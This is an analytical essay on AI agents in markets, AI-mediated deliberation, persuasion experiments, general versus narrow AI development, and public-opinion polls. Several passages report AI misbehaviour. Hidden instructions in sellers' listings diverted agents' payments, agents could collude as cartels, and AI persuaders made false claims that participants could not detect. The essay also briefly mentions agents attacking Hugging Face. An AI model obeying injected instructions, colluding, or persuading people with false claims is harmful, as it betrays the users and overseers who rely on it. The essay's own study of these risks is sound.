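In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one version, the customers wanted particular Mexican dishes and amenities such as live music, and their agents had to find out which restaurants offered them and at what price. A meal that lacked anything the customer wanted counted as worthless. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Increasing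 the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant in this market would gain more by answering faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes agents will improve on existing markets, because prices can guide an economy as Hayek described only if buyers compare them.

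Some restaurants' descriptions also contained hidden instructions to the agents. With GPT-4o, these often diverted every payment to the cheating restaurant, but they had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Still, resisting manipulation and comparing offers seem to be separate skills, because Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests.

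### Collusion, unequal agents and central planning

Companies' agents could form a cartel as quickly as residents' agents could form a coalition. For example, the agents of two warehouse companies that want the same site could agree not to bid against each other. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of AI agents colluded. Krier's proposal would partly address this by making agents' offers public and auditable, which would give regulators more evidence than a private conversation between executives does. Public offers would help much less if the agents learned to keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

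Cartels are also hard to hold together because each member gains by cheating, but the same incentive undermines agreements that would be good for everyone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that automate more than is good for them collectively. Each company would gain by breaking a pact to automate less, even if negotiating the pact cost nothing.

There is better evidence for the worry about unequal agents. Krier replies that agents will get cheap, that governments could pay for a basic agent for everyone, as they pay for public defenders, and that users will abandon agents that serve them badly. *Project Deal* casts doubt on the last claim. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, so people with the weaker agent had little reason to switch. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce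 Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users also can't easily see whether an agent favours sponsored products. Independent tests of agents would help with both problems, but they wouldn't help a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Krier raises this case himself and leaves the question of who starts with which rights to existing law and democratic politics.

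Some people will see AI planning as a return to central planning. Hayek wrote his essay in response to Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism, and Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later criticised Hayek. Sensors and AI weaken Hayek's 1945 argument, because they let a planner collect far more local knowledge. But the planner still has to ask people about whatever sensors can't measure, and people can exaggerate. The owner of a power station might overstate its costs to a grid operator, just as the neighbours overstated their losses to the warehouse. Grid operators can manage this problem because an engineer can check how much fuel a station burns. It would be much harder to manage across a whole economy, where the planner would need to know how much millions of people value things like a quiet street or a shorter commute.

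Leaving everything to separate agents can also go wrong. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a dozen agents that request a licence for the same work at once. The creator's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, and the talks can end in deadlock even though a deal would have suited everyone. A commenter on Krier's essay made the related point that, now that AI can produce a tailored CV in seconds, employers get flooded with them, and the effort of applying no longer shows who really wants the job.

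## Could AI help governments and citizens decide?

A government can ask people how much they value a quiet street, let them debate it, and then make a decision that binds everyone, even though that value can't be measured directly. Suppose a city is considering closing a shopping street to cars. An AI system could sort residents' letters, forecast traffic on nearby roads, help shopkeepers and cyclists look for a plan they can both accept, recommend a plan to the council, or close the street without asking anyone. People have proposed AI for all of these jobs, and the objections get stronger as the system gets more authority.

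### From paperwork to decisions

The British government has tested AI on the administrative work of sorting letters. In 2025 its Consult tool grouped more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers, into themes that officials could check. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) lists thirteen uses of AI in democratic life, many of them similarly modest, such as summarising parliamentary debates or tracking whether politicians keep their campaign promises. However, Reber warns that researchers are much better at evaluating a translation than a summary of a political debate. If a summary leaves out some people's letters, a council that reads only the summary might never find out.

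Forecasting is further along. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies national weather services, began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. Officials still decide whether to evacuate a town. Weather forecasts can be checked quickly against the actual weather, but a forecast of what a new tax will do can't be checked as quickly.

Some courts use software for advice. In Wisconsin, judges can consult COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider the score but can't let it determine the sentence. This rule is hard to enforce because nobody can see how much the score influenced a judge.

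In the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, and it sent out demands for repayment with little human checking. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated. The government later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. The scheme used simple arithmetic, and a good AI system might have avoided the error. But a system that makes decisions also needs a goal, and Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no established science can determine what a society should optimise.

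### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator tries to find a statement that people who disagree can all endorse. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

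1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many drafts of a group statement.
3. Another model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The members then rank several winning drafts themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
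5. Each member privately criticises the statement. The machine writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account and selects among them in the same way. Finally, the members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine produces 16 drafts for each predicted election, and the members see four winners when they vote.

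The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two don't, and the machine writes three almost identical drafts in favour and one against. If everyone voted for a single favourite, the three supporters could split their votes and the opposing draft could win with two. In pairwise comparisons, the opposing draft loses to each of the others by three votes to two.

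The method also ignores how strongly people feel, so a member can't gain by claiming to hate a draft she only dislikes, unlike the warehouse's neighbours, who could gain by overstating their losses. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give this as a reason to use rankings. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. A member might still gain by writing a more extreme opinion than she holds to pull the drafts her way.

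*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a model predicts most of the votes. If it wrongly predicts what a member would like, it can eliminate a draft that the group would have chosen, without anyone in the group ever seeing it.

### Did it help people agree?

The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online platform without trying to match the makeup of the population. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and their statements didn't go through a round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and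 less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

Group members also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly equivalent to one person in the minority changing sides in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read each other's opinions, which suggests that the mediation made the difference. A human mediator may be able to achieve the same result, since opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

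A mediator could produce agreement by ignoring the minority. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by having another language model place each opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statement. After the criticisms, their influence rose to 36%. But people's own opinions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

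These are averages, and a minority can still lose badly. Under the Schulze method, a draft that three of five members rank first wins even if the other two hate it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* therefore looks for voting rules that let a minority, such as 30% of the participants, rule out the statements it dislikes most.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population. It had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which real assemblies usually include. Agreement rose by a similar amount, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group believes something false about asylum, its statement may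 repeat it.

### Is agreement the right target?

Some critics think the machine shouldn't be designed around consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that even Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching it. If the shopkeepers and cyclists disagree about what the street is for, a statement they can all sign may hide the choice the council has to make. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is reasonable, but the machine selects drafts by predicted approval, so a draft that describes the disagreement will be selected only if members are predicted to prefer it to the others.

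Researchers have also tested whether people decide better with AI's help. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) warns that people can be satisfied with an AI facilitator that hasn't improved their reasoning. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with a right answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement, without knowing who the best candidate was. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of the groups with AI and 32.6% of those without.

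Part of this large improvement may come from agreement itself, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. The experiment also had no human facilitators for comparison. Political questions rarely have a right answer that someone can look up afterwards, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to a council.

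AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that when group members first thought the issue through with an AI, the distance between the group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points during discussion, compared with 0.37 points when they hadn't. Opinions moved by about the same amount overall either way, so the AI mainly affected how close together they ended up.

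Simpler automation has had far more use. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that hosted more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. The platform manages the speaking queue and the agenda, encourages quiet people to talk and can suggest arguments the group has neglected, but participants aren't asked to agree. In a randomised trial in Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform and in human-moderated discussions, both by video and face to face. If such simple automation can replace a human moderator this well, many discussions may not need anything as elaborate as the Habermas Machine.

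The best argument for AI mediation is that it could include far more people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that each extra participant would add little to the cost. The Habermas Machine wrote a statement in seconds while human mediators needed minutes, but Tessler and colleagues tested it only on groups of up to five. A city of a million people would also have to find time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would save time but bring back the problem of describing complicated preferences to an agent. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) discusses a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. If people who distrust AI stay away, the remaining participants won't represent the city, even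 if the mediation is fair.

### A mediator can also persuade

A system that predicts what people will accept could also help someone steer them. Suppose ten of the 16 drafts about the shopping street were almost equally popular. An operator who wanted the street closed could have the system pick, from those ten, the one that most favors closing it, and the members would still see a statement most of them liked.

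A mediator could also be slanted without anyone intending it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models from several families consistently push texts on contested topics in one direction when they draft or improve them. In simulations, these slants spread through a social network and shifted opinion. The paper also found that a feature on the social network X, which uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, favoured the pro-life side on abortion. The researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model, a cause that would have been very hard to find without access to those instructions.

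The strongest evidence of AI's persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds about British policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

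AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

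These systems had instructions to persuade, so the results don't show that a mediator would sway people. They do suggest that a mediator's design affects how much it could. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words and the members couldn't talk to it, so it had little opportunity to persuade them by sheer volume. A chatbot that discussed the street with each resident for an hour would have much more. Capping the length of its messages would be a simple precaution, although it wouldn't stop an operator from choosing slanted drafts.

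The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about people's long-term beliefs, but less so if a citizens' panel votes the same day as the conversation.

### Who is responsible for the decision?

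Even a perfectly neutral system would face an objection about legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that others have to obey:

1. A government's decision binds people who disagree with it. If the city closes the street, a shopkeeper who opposed the plan has to live with it.
2. The government has the right to impose the decision on her only if the people who made it are accountable, meaning that they have to justify it and can lose their positions if they do badly.
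3. An AI system can't be accountable in this way, because it has no position to lose and nobody can vote it out.
4. So if an AI system makes the decision, it has no authority over the shopkeeper, even if it chose the best plan.

One reply is that good results can be enough. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. This is plausible when everyone has the same aim, such as keeping a bridge from collapsing, but much less so for the street, because the shopkeeper and the cyclist want different things and there is no neutral standard for the best plan. David Estlund has also argued that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

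A more practical reply is to let AI advise and have an elected official decide. This meets the objection if the official has the time and knowledge to reject the AI's advice. If she approves 500 recommendations a day, the AI system is making the decisions, even though she is blamed for them. Ministers were in charge of Robodebt throughout, yet it sent people false debts for years.

Accountable people could also choose the rule in advance and let a machine apply it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating kidneys for transplant. Patients, doctors and others argued over what should count, in a process that took 20 years and produced a formula that weighs ten factors. A patient who objects to the formula can see what it contains and ask the people who adopted it to defend it. She couldn't do this with a language model, whose reasons are hard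 to inspect and whose answers can vary. The researchers accept that this threatens legitimacy, and they want developers to build explicit fairness rules into AI mediators and monitor whether the systems follow them.

Defenders of AI mediation can say that the machine imposes nothing on a group's members, because they vote on the statement themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues that, besides endorsing the statement, people must be able to trace how the system represented them and contest it. The vote also gives no say to people outside the group. Ordinary citizens' assemblies have the same problem, which is why most only make recommendations and leave the decision to officials whom the wider public can vote out.

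## Can useful capabilities be built without building everything else?

A citizens' assembly could recommend that AI developers put better government first and fusion power second. The ranking would matter only if developers could build the capabilities one goal needs without building everything else. Some leaders of the biggest AI companies instead plan to build a system that can do almost any intellectual work and then use it on the other problems.

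### The argument for general intelligence first

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, pitched the company to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". He still stood by the plan in a conversation at Stanford in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026). By solving intelligence he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind.

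Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has similar hopes. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Elsewhere he wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that with too little computing power, somebody would have to choose between them. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* quotes him as saying that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build."

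Neither man sets out a formal argument, but their conclusion seems to need four premises:

1. One system can learn to do nearly all intellectual work.
2. Building it takes less money or time than building a separate system for each problem.
3. The other goals are mostly waiting for more intelligence, so the system would achieve them quickly.
4. People can keep the system working on what they want.
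5. So developers should build general intelligence first, and nobody has to choose between the other goals in advance.

The first premise gets more plausible every year. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that models still couldn't come up with worthwhile questions, and that they could solve an Olympiad problem and then fail at elementary maths. He suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it discovered general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Models have improved since that conversation, and by June he expected AGI around 2030. He also thinks any real system has to specialise to some extent, because its time and memory are limited. This limit barely weakens the argument, since a system could be slightly worse than the best specialist in every field and still be useful in all of them.

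The second premise depends on how many problems people want to solve. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, imagines that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and then $1 billion more for each task. The general model is no cheaper for one task but far cheaper for ten. The result changes if narrow models are cheap, say $10 billion each:

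| Tasks | Separate models at $1,000bn each | Separate models at $10bn each | General model, then $1bn per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000bn | $10bn | $1,000bn |
| 10 | $10,000bn | $100bn | $1,009bn |
| 100 | $100,000bn | $1,000bn | $1,099bn |
| 200 | $200,000bn | $2,000bn | $1,199bn |

If narrow models are cheap, a general model is worth building only when there are at least 112 tasks for it to do. A government that wanted better weather forecasts and a fusion reactor could reasonably build narrow systems, but a company that hopes to sell to every industry has good reason to build a general one.

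Hassabis doesn't think the benefits have to wait for AGI. He told the Stanford audience that, if he could have chosen, researchers would have built AGI slowly in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they would have used parts of the work to make specialised systems like AlphaFold, his company's protein model.

The third premise is true of only some goals. In the invented 100-week research project described earlier, laboratory work would still take 60 weeks even if thinking took no time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions a much bolder version of the premise, in which automated AI research leads within a few years to spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI wants forecasters to think harder about what it takes to build such things.

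AI can sometimes avoid a slow step. Working out the structure of a single protein used to take years, and AlphaFold predicts one in seconds. But Hassabis looks for three things in a problem before using today's AI on it: a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding has all three. The dispute over closing a shopping street has no clear objective, because the shopkeeper and the cyclist want different things, and a more capable system wouldn't change that.

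The fourth premise is the weakest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports their point. Competition makes the problem worse. Hassabis calls this competition a prisoners' dilemma, because a company that takes longer to make a system safe gives its rivals an advantage.

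Even if all four premises were true, people would still have to choose which projects to pursue. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that when useful intelligence gets cheaper, "more work becomes worth doing". If so, demand for computing power will grow along with the supply. Twenty gigawatts might be enough for both the cancer research and the tutoring, but by then people would also have batteries, fertiliser and many other projects to consider. Building general intelligence first would postpone the choice and probably leave it to whoever owned the computers.

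### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different way to get the same benefits, which he called comprehensive AI services. Developers would build many systems, each with a limited job, and some would help develop others. His standard example is a translation system, which takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It could contain more knowledge of chemistry or history than any human translator has, without having any plans for the future.

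Drexler wants developers to avoid building a single agent that pursues open-ended aims of its own, but he doesn't want them to stop short of superhuman ability. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how AI services could handle a big project, much as institutions do now. For a new power grid, competing models would propose plans and criticise each other's. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out its parts within fixed budgets, and other systems would watch for problems. Drexler argues that this structure can be trustworthy even with some untrustworthy components.

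Some parts of the proposal have held up better than others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler did not anticipate foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. One commenter on the essay says that the field could have developed as Drexler described, but instead produced three big laboratories with three big models, whose copies share the same values and memories. The essay's author replies that GPT-4, then the leading model, was still a bounded service and did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals.

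That reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. Still, a company can give a general model a small job, a budget and a supervisor, so Drexler's advice about how to use AI may still apply even though the field trained its models differently. But building many services on one model adds a risk that his modular design lacks, since a flaw in the model can appear in every service, including those meant to catch mistakes.

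### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues go further and propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

Suppose one theory of why metals turn brittle has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 90% chance that a new alloy will survive in a fusion reactor. A rival theory has a 30% chance of being right and implies a 20% chance of survival. The system would weight each prediction by the probability that its theory is right, giving a 69% chance of survival overall. Bengio and colleagues think such predictions could also help scientists choose experiments, for instance by finding a test for which the theories predict different results.

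Predictions can influence events, as when a forecast that a candidate will lose discourages her supporters from voting. To avoid this, the system could predict what would happen if it didn't exist.

A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63%.

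Bengio and colleagues describe a research programme, not a finished system. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a simple program that queries it for the next action and then carries that action out, so safety would depend on how people used the system as well as on how it worked internally. Companies would also have to accept a product that can't do the work customers now pay for agents to do.

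### Do skills come in a bundle?

If training a model in one skill also gave it most others, even narrow goals would lead to general systems. There is some evidence that skills carry over. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model reached gold, although it had received extra training in mathematics. daily.dev's *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model has since disproved a mathematical conjecture, and that Google is moving from specialised scientific tools toward general agents.

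But skills don't carry over evenly from one field to another. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but not in software engineering. AlphaFold, a specialised model, still has more than three million users. It learned from about 150,000 known protein structures, which are nothing like ordinary text. General models have probably overtaken specialised ones fastest in work that consists of language, code or proofs.

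Developers can combine general models with specialised tools. The Decoder reports Hassabis's suggestion that a general model could pass each question to the right specialised tool. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli describes FunSearch, in which a language model proposes new algorithms, a separate program scores them, and a search builds on the best. Some of the model's "hallucinations" turned out to be new insights, which the scoring program could separate from the nonsense. Keeping a capability in a separate tool gives the operator some control, since it's easier to disconnect a tool than to remove a skill from a model.

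A narrow task can benefit from broad knowledge. Drexler's translator, for example, gets better as it learns more about engineering and psychology. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what an AI system knows as one way to reduce risk, but removing that knowledge would make the translator worse at its job as well as safer. Limiting what a system can do may reduce its usefulness less. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, capping the speed and length of the AI's replies removed its advantage over practised debaters.

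### One skill, two uses

Narrow systems can still be dangerous, because many useful skills are dual-use: they can help people do harm as well as good. One example is finding software flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber did when it listed flaws in Firefox. Another is predicting how poisonous a molecule is, which could help a chemist rule out the most poisonous candidates but could also help someone choose a poison.

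But being narrow limits the damage. The poison model can't find a supplier, write a convincing order or talk an inexperienced user through a failed reaction. A general agent might help with all of this, so it could make more people dangerous even if it knew less chemistry. Counting capabilities one at a time seems inadequate to me, because the risk often comes from their combination.

Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests, or limit who can use them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Limiting access protects Firefox's users only if the right people get access. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need the model as much as a large security company does, but may find it harder to get approval.

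### Building the protection first

Even if society gets both the helpful and the harmful uses, it can try to get the helpful ones first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drexler's report recommends looking for opportunities to do this in AI.

Suppose software companies get a model that finds software flaws three months before criminals have anything as good. The companies need one month to write the repairs, and their slowest customers take another four to install them, so those customers are exposed for two months. The companies could close this gap by repairing and updating faster, or governments could close it by delaying criminals' access to such a model. A three-month lead is realistic, since Hassabis says it takes only a few months for the public to get roughly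 what the leading laboratories have.

Cyber defenders could eventually prevent software flaws instead of racing attackers to find them. Drexler expects AI to write programs together with computer-checkable mathematical proofs that they work as specified. But a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, and a lot of old software without such proofs would still be in use.

Biological defence needs a longer head start than software defence, because people have to manufacture, test and distribute a vaccine, while a software repair can reach a computer in minutes. Some protective technologies are much better candidates for this head start than others because they offer little to an attacker, such as sensors that detect a new virus in sewage and filters that clean the air in schools. Research on how a virus might escape a vaccine is riskier, since it could help someone design a virus that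 does.

In AI safety research, the protective technologies include guardrails like Bengio's and better ways to test agents. OpenAI's safety work has grown quickly, but that doesn't put it ahead of capabilities work if the latter grows just as fast. Safety and capabilities are also hard to separate. For example, training models on human feedback helped them follow people's wishes and also helped make chatbots a very popular product.

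A general objection is that nobody controls the order of inventions. Hassabis preferred to build specialised systems first and AGI later, and he was one of the people best placed to make that happen. But language models worked surprisingly well, chatbots made them commercially valuable, and companies began racing each other. Rivals can also copy a dangerous technology that one company holds back.

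Defenders of the approach can reply that they don't need to control the whole order of development. In the example above, two more months would have protected every customer. Funders can pay for air filters and software repairs without predicting the next decade of AI, and these would be worth having even if the predictions were wrong. This reply is convincing for technologies that people can develop separately, but much less so for a general model, which gets better at attack and defence in the same training run. Developers of such a model can mostly control only who uses it first.

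### Holding back superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controlled, and strong public support for building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, along with Prince Harry and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. One count put the number of signatories at 71,390.

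The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, not on all AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems, and contrasts them with superintelligence. The statement's preamble, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". AlphaFold falls far short of that description. AGI in Hassabis's sense might not meet it either, because matching people isn't the same as greatly outperforming them.

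Under this definition, a system that was far better than people at hacking and biology but poor at writing novels could escape the ban and still be extremely dangerous. Regulators would probably need to limit particular capabilities, or the computing power used in training, before anyone built such a system. A ban in one country would also do little to stop developers in another.

Requiring public buy-in is unusual because it would give ordinary people a say in whether a capability should exist at all. The institute's own poll found majority support for the statement, but the statement doesn't define the buy-in needed to lift the ban. A government applying this requirement would have to decide how large a majority it needed and whether people should hear the arguments before they answered.

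## What do opinion polls say the public wants from AI?

The Future of Life Institute's poll tested support for a ban and also asked Americans to rate reasons for building advanced AI. A month later, Anthropic began a much larger survey of what Americans hope AI will do. Curing disease came first in both, with 83% in the Future of Life Institute's poll and 48% in Anthropic's. Most of this gap comes from how the two surveys asked their questions, and polls about the pace of AI have similar problems.

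### Two surveys of hopes

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the institute's results. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel in the week to 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. They then rated seven possible benefits one at a time, as good or bad reasons to develop it:

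| Benefit | Good reason | Bad reason | Neither, or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Faster economic growth | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| New institutions for coordination and cooperation | 57% | 15% | 28% |

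More than a quarter of respondents had no view either way on new institutions, perhaps because they couldn't picture one. The 57% is therefore weak evidence that the public wants AI to help people bargain or govern.

Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was in the top three for 48% of respondents, helping people with disabilities for 36%, and technological progress and making life easier for 23% each. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular choices.

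Both sponsors have a stake in the answers, since Anthropic sells AI and the institute campaigns against superintelligence. But both published results that don't suit them. Anthropic reported that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and the institute reported the 83%. A sponsor can influence a poll more easily by choosing what goes on the list and what people read first than by withholding results.

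### Why 48% and 83% don't conflict

People who rate seven benefits can approve of all seven, but people who pick three hopes from 17 have to leave out 14, even if they like them. If people had spread their picks evenly, each hope would have got about 18%, and curing disease got 2.7 times that. In the institute's poll, the average benefit got 68%, and 83% is only 1.2 times that.

The same 100 people could produce both results. Suppose 83 of them think curing disease is a good reason to build AI, and 48 of those put it in their top three. The other 35 also want cures, but each has three goals that matter more to them. The 83% measures only approval, so a funder who can't pay for everything needs something more like the 48%, which reflects how people rank the goal against others.

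Asking people to pick three goals from a list still doesn't show how much more they want their first choice than their fourth, and the result depends on how the list groups the goals. A single entry for "cheaper, cleaner energy" would attract both people who worry about their bills and people who worry about the climate. If it were split into two entries, both might get too few picks to rank high.

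Anthropic's own figures on fears can mislead for the same reason. Respondents could flag as many of 20 harms as they liked, and Anthropic warns that the results aren't comparable with its figures on hopes. The 64% who flagged job loss, the most common fear, therefore don't show that more people fear losing work than hope for cures.

People can also want AI to do something and still doubt that it will. In an October 2026 survey of more than 2,500 Americans, fewer than a third saw a high chance of AI creating many jobs, making everyday tasks easier or giving the United States a technological lead, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Even in medicine, the most popular goal, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided in March about AI's effect on health care.

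### Descriptions, agreement and who answers

The description that Bryson Gillette's respondents read probably affected their answers. It listed tasks such as running a company's strategy for years without supervision, and mentioned critics' warnings of significant risks. Without it, though, many people would have rated whatever they imagined, perhaps a slightly better chatbot. A pollster could measure the effect by giving the description to only half the sample.

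The institute's respondents also rated reasons to build superhuman AI, after reading that it might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason, 25 points below the share who said the same about curing diseases with expert-level AI. Some may have feared the more powerful system, and others may have wanted cures without wanting to live forever. The poll changed both the technology and the wording, so its results can't separate these explanations.

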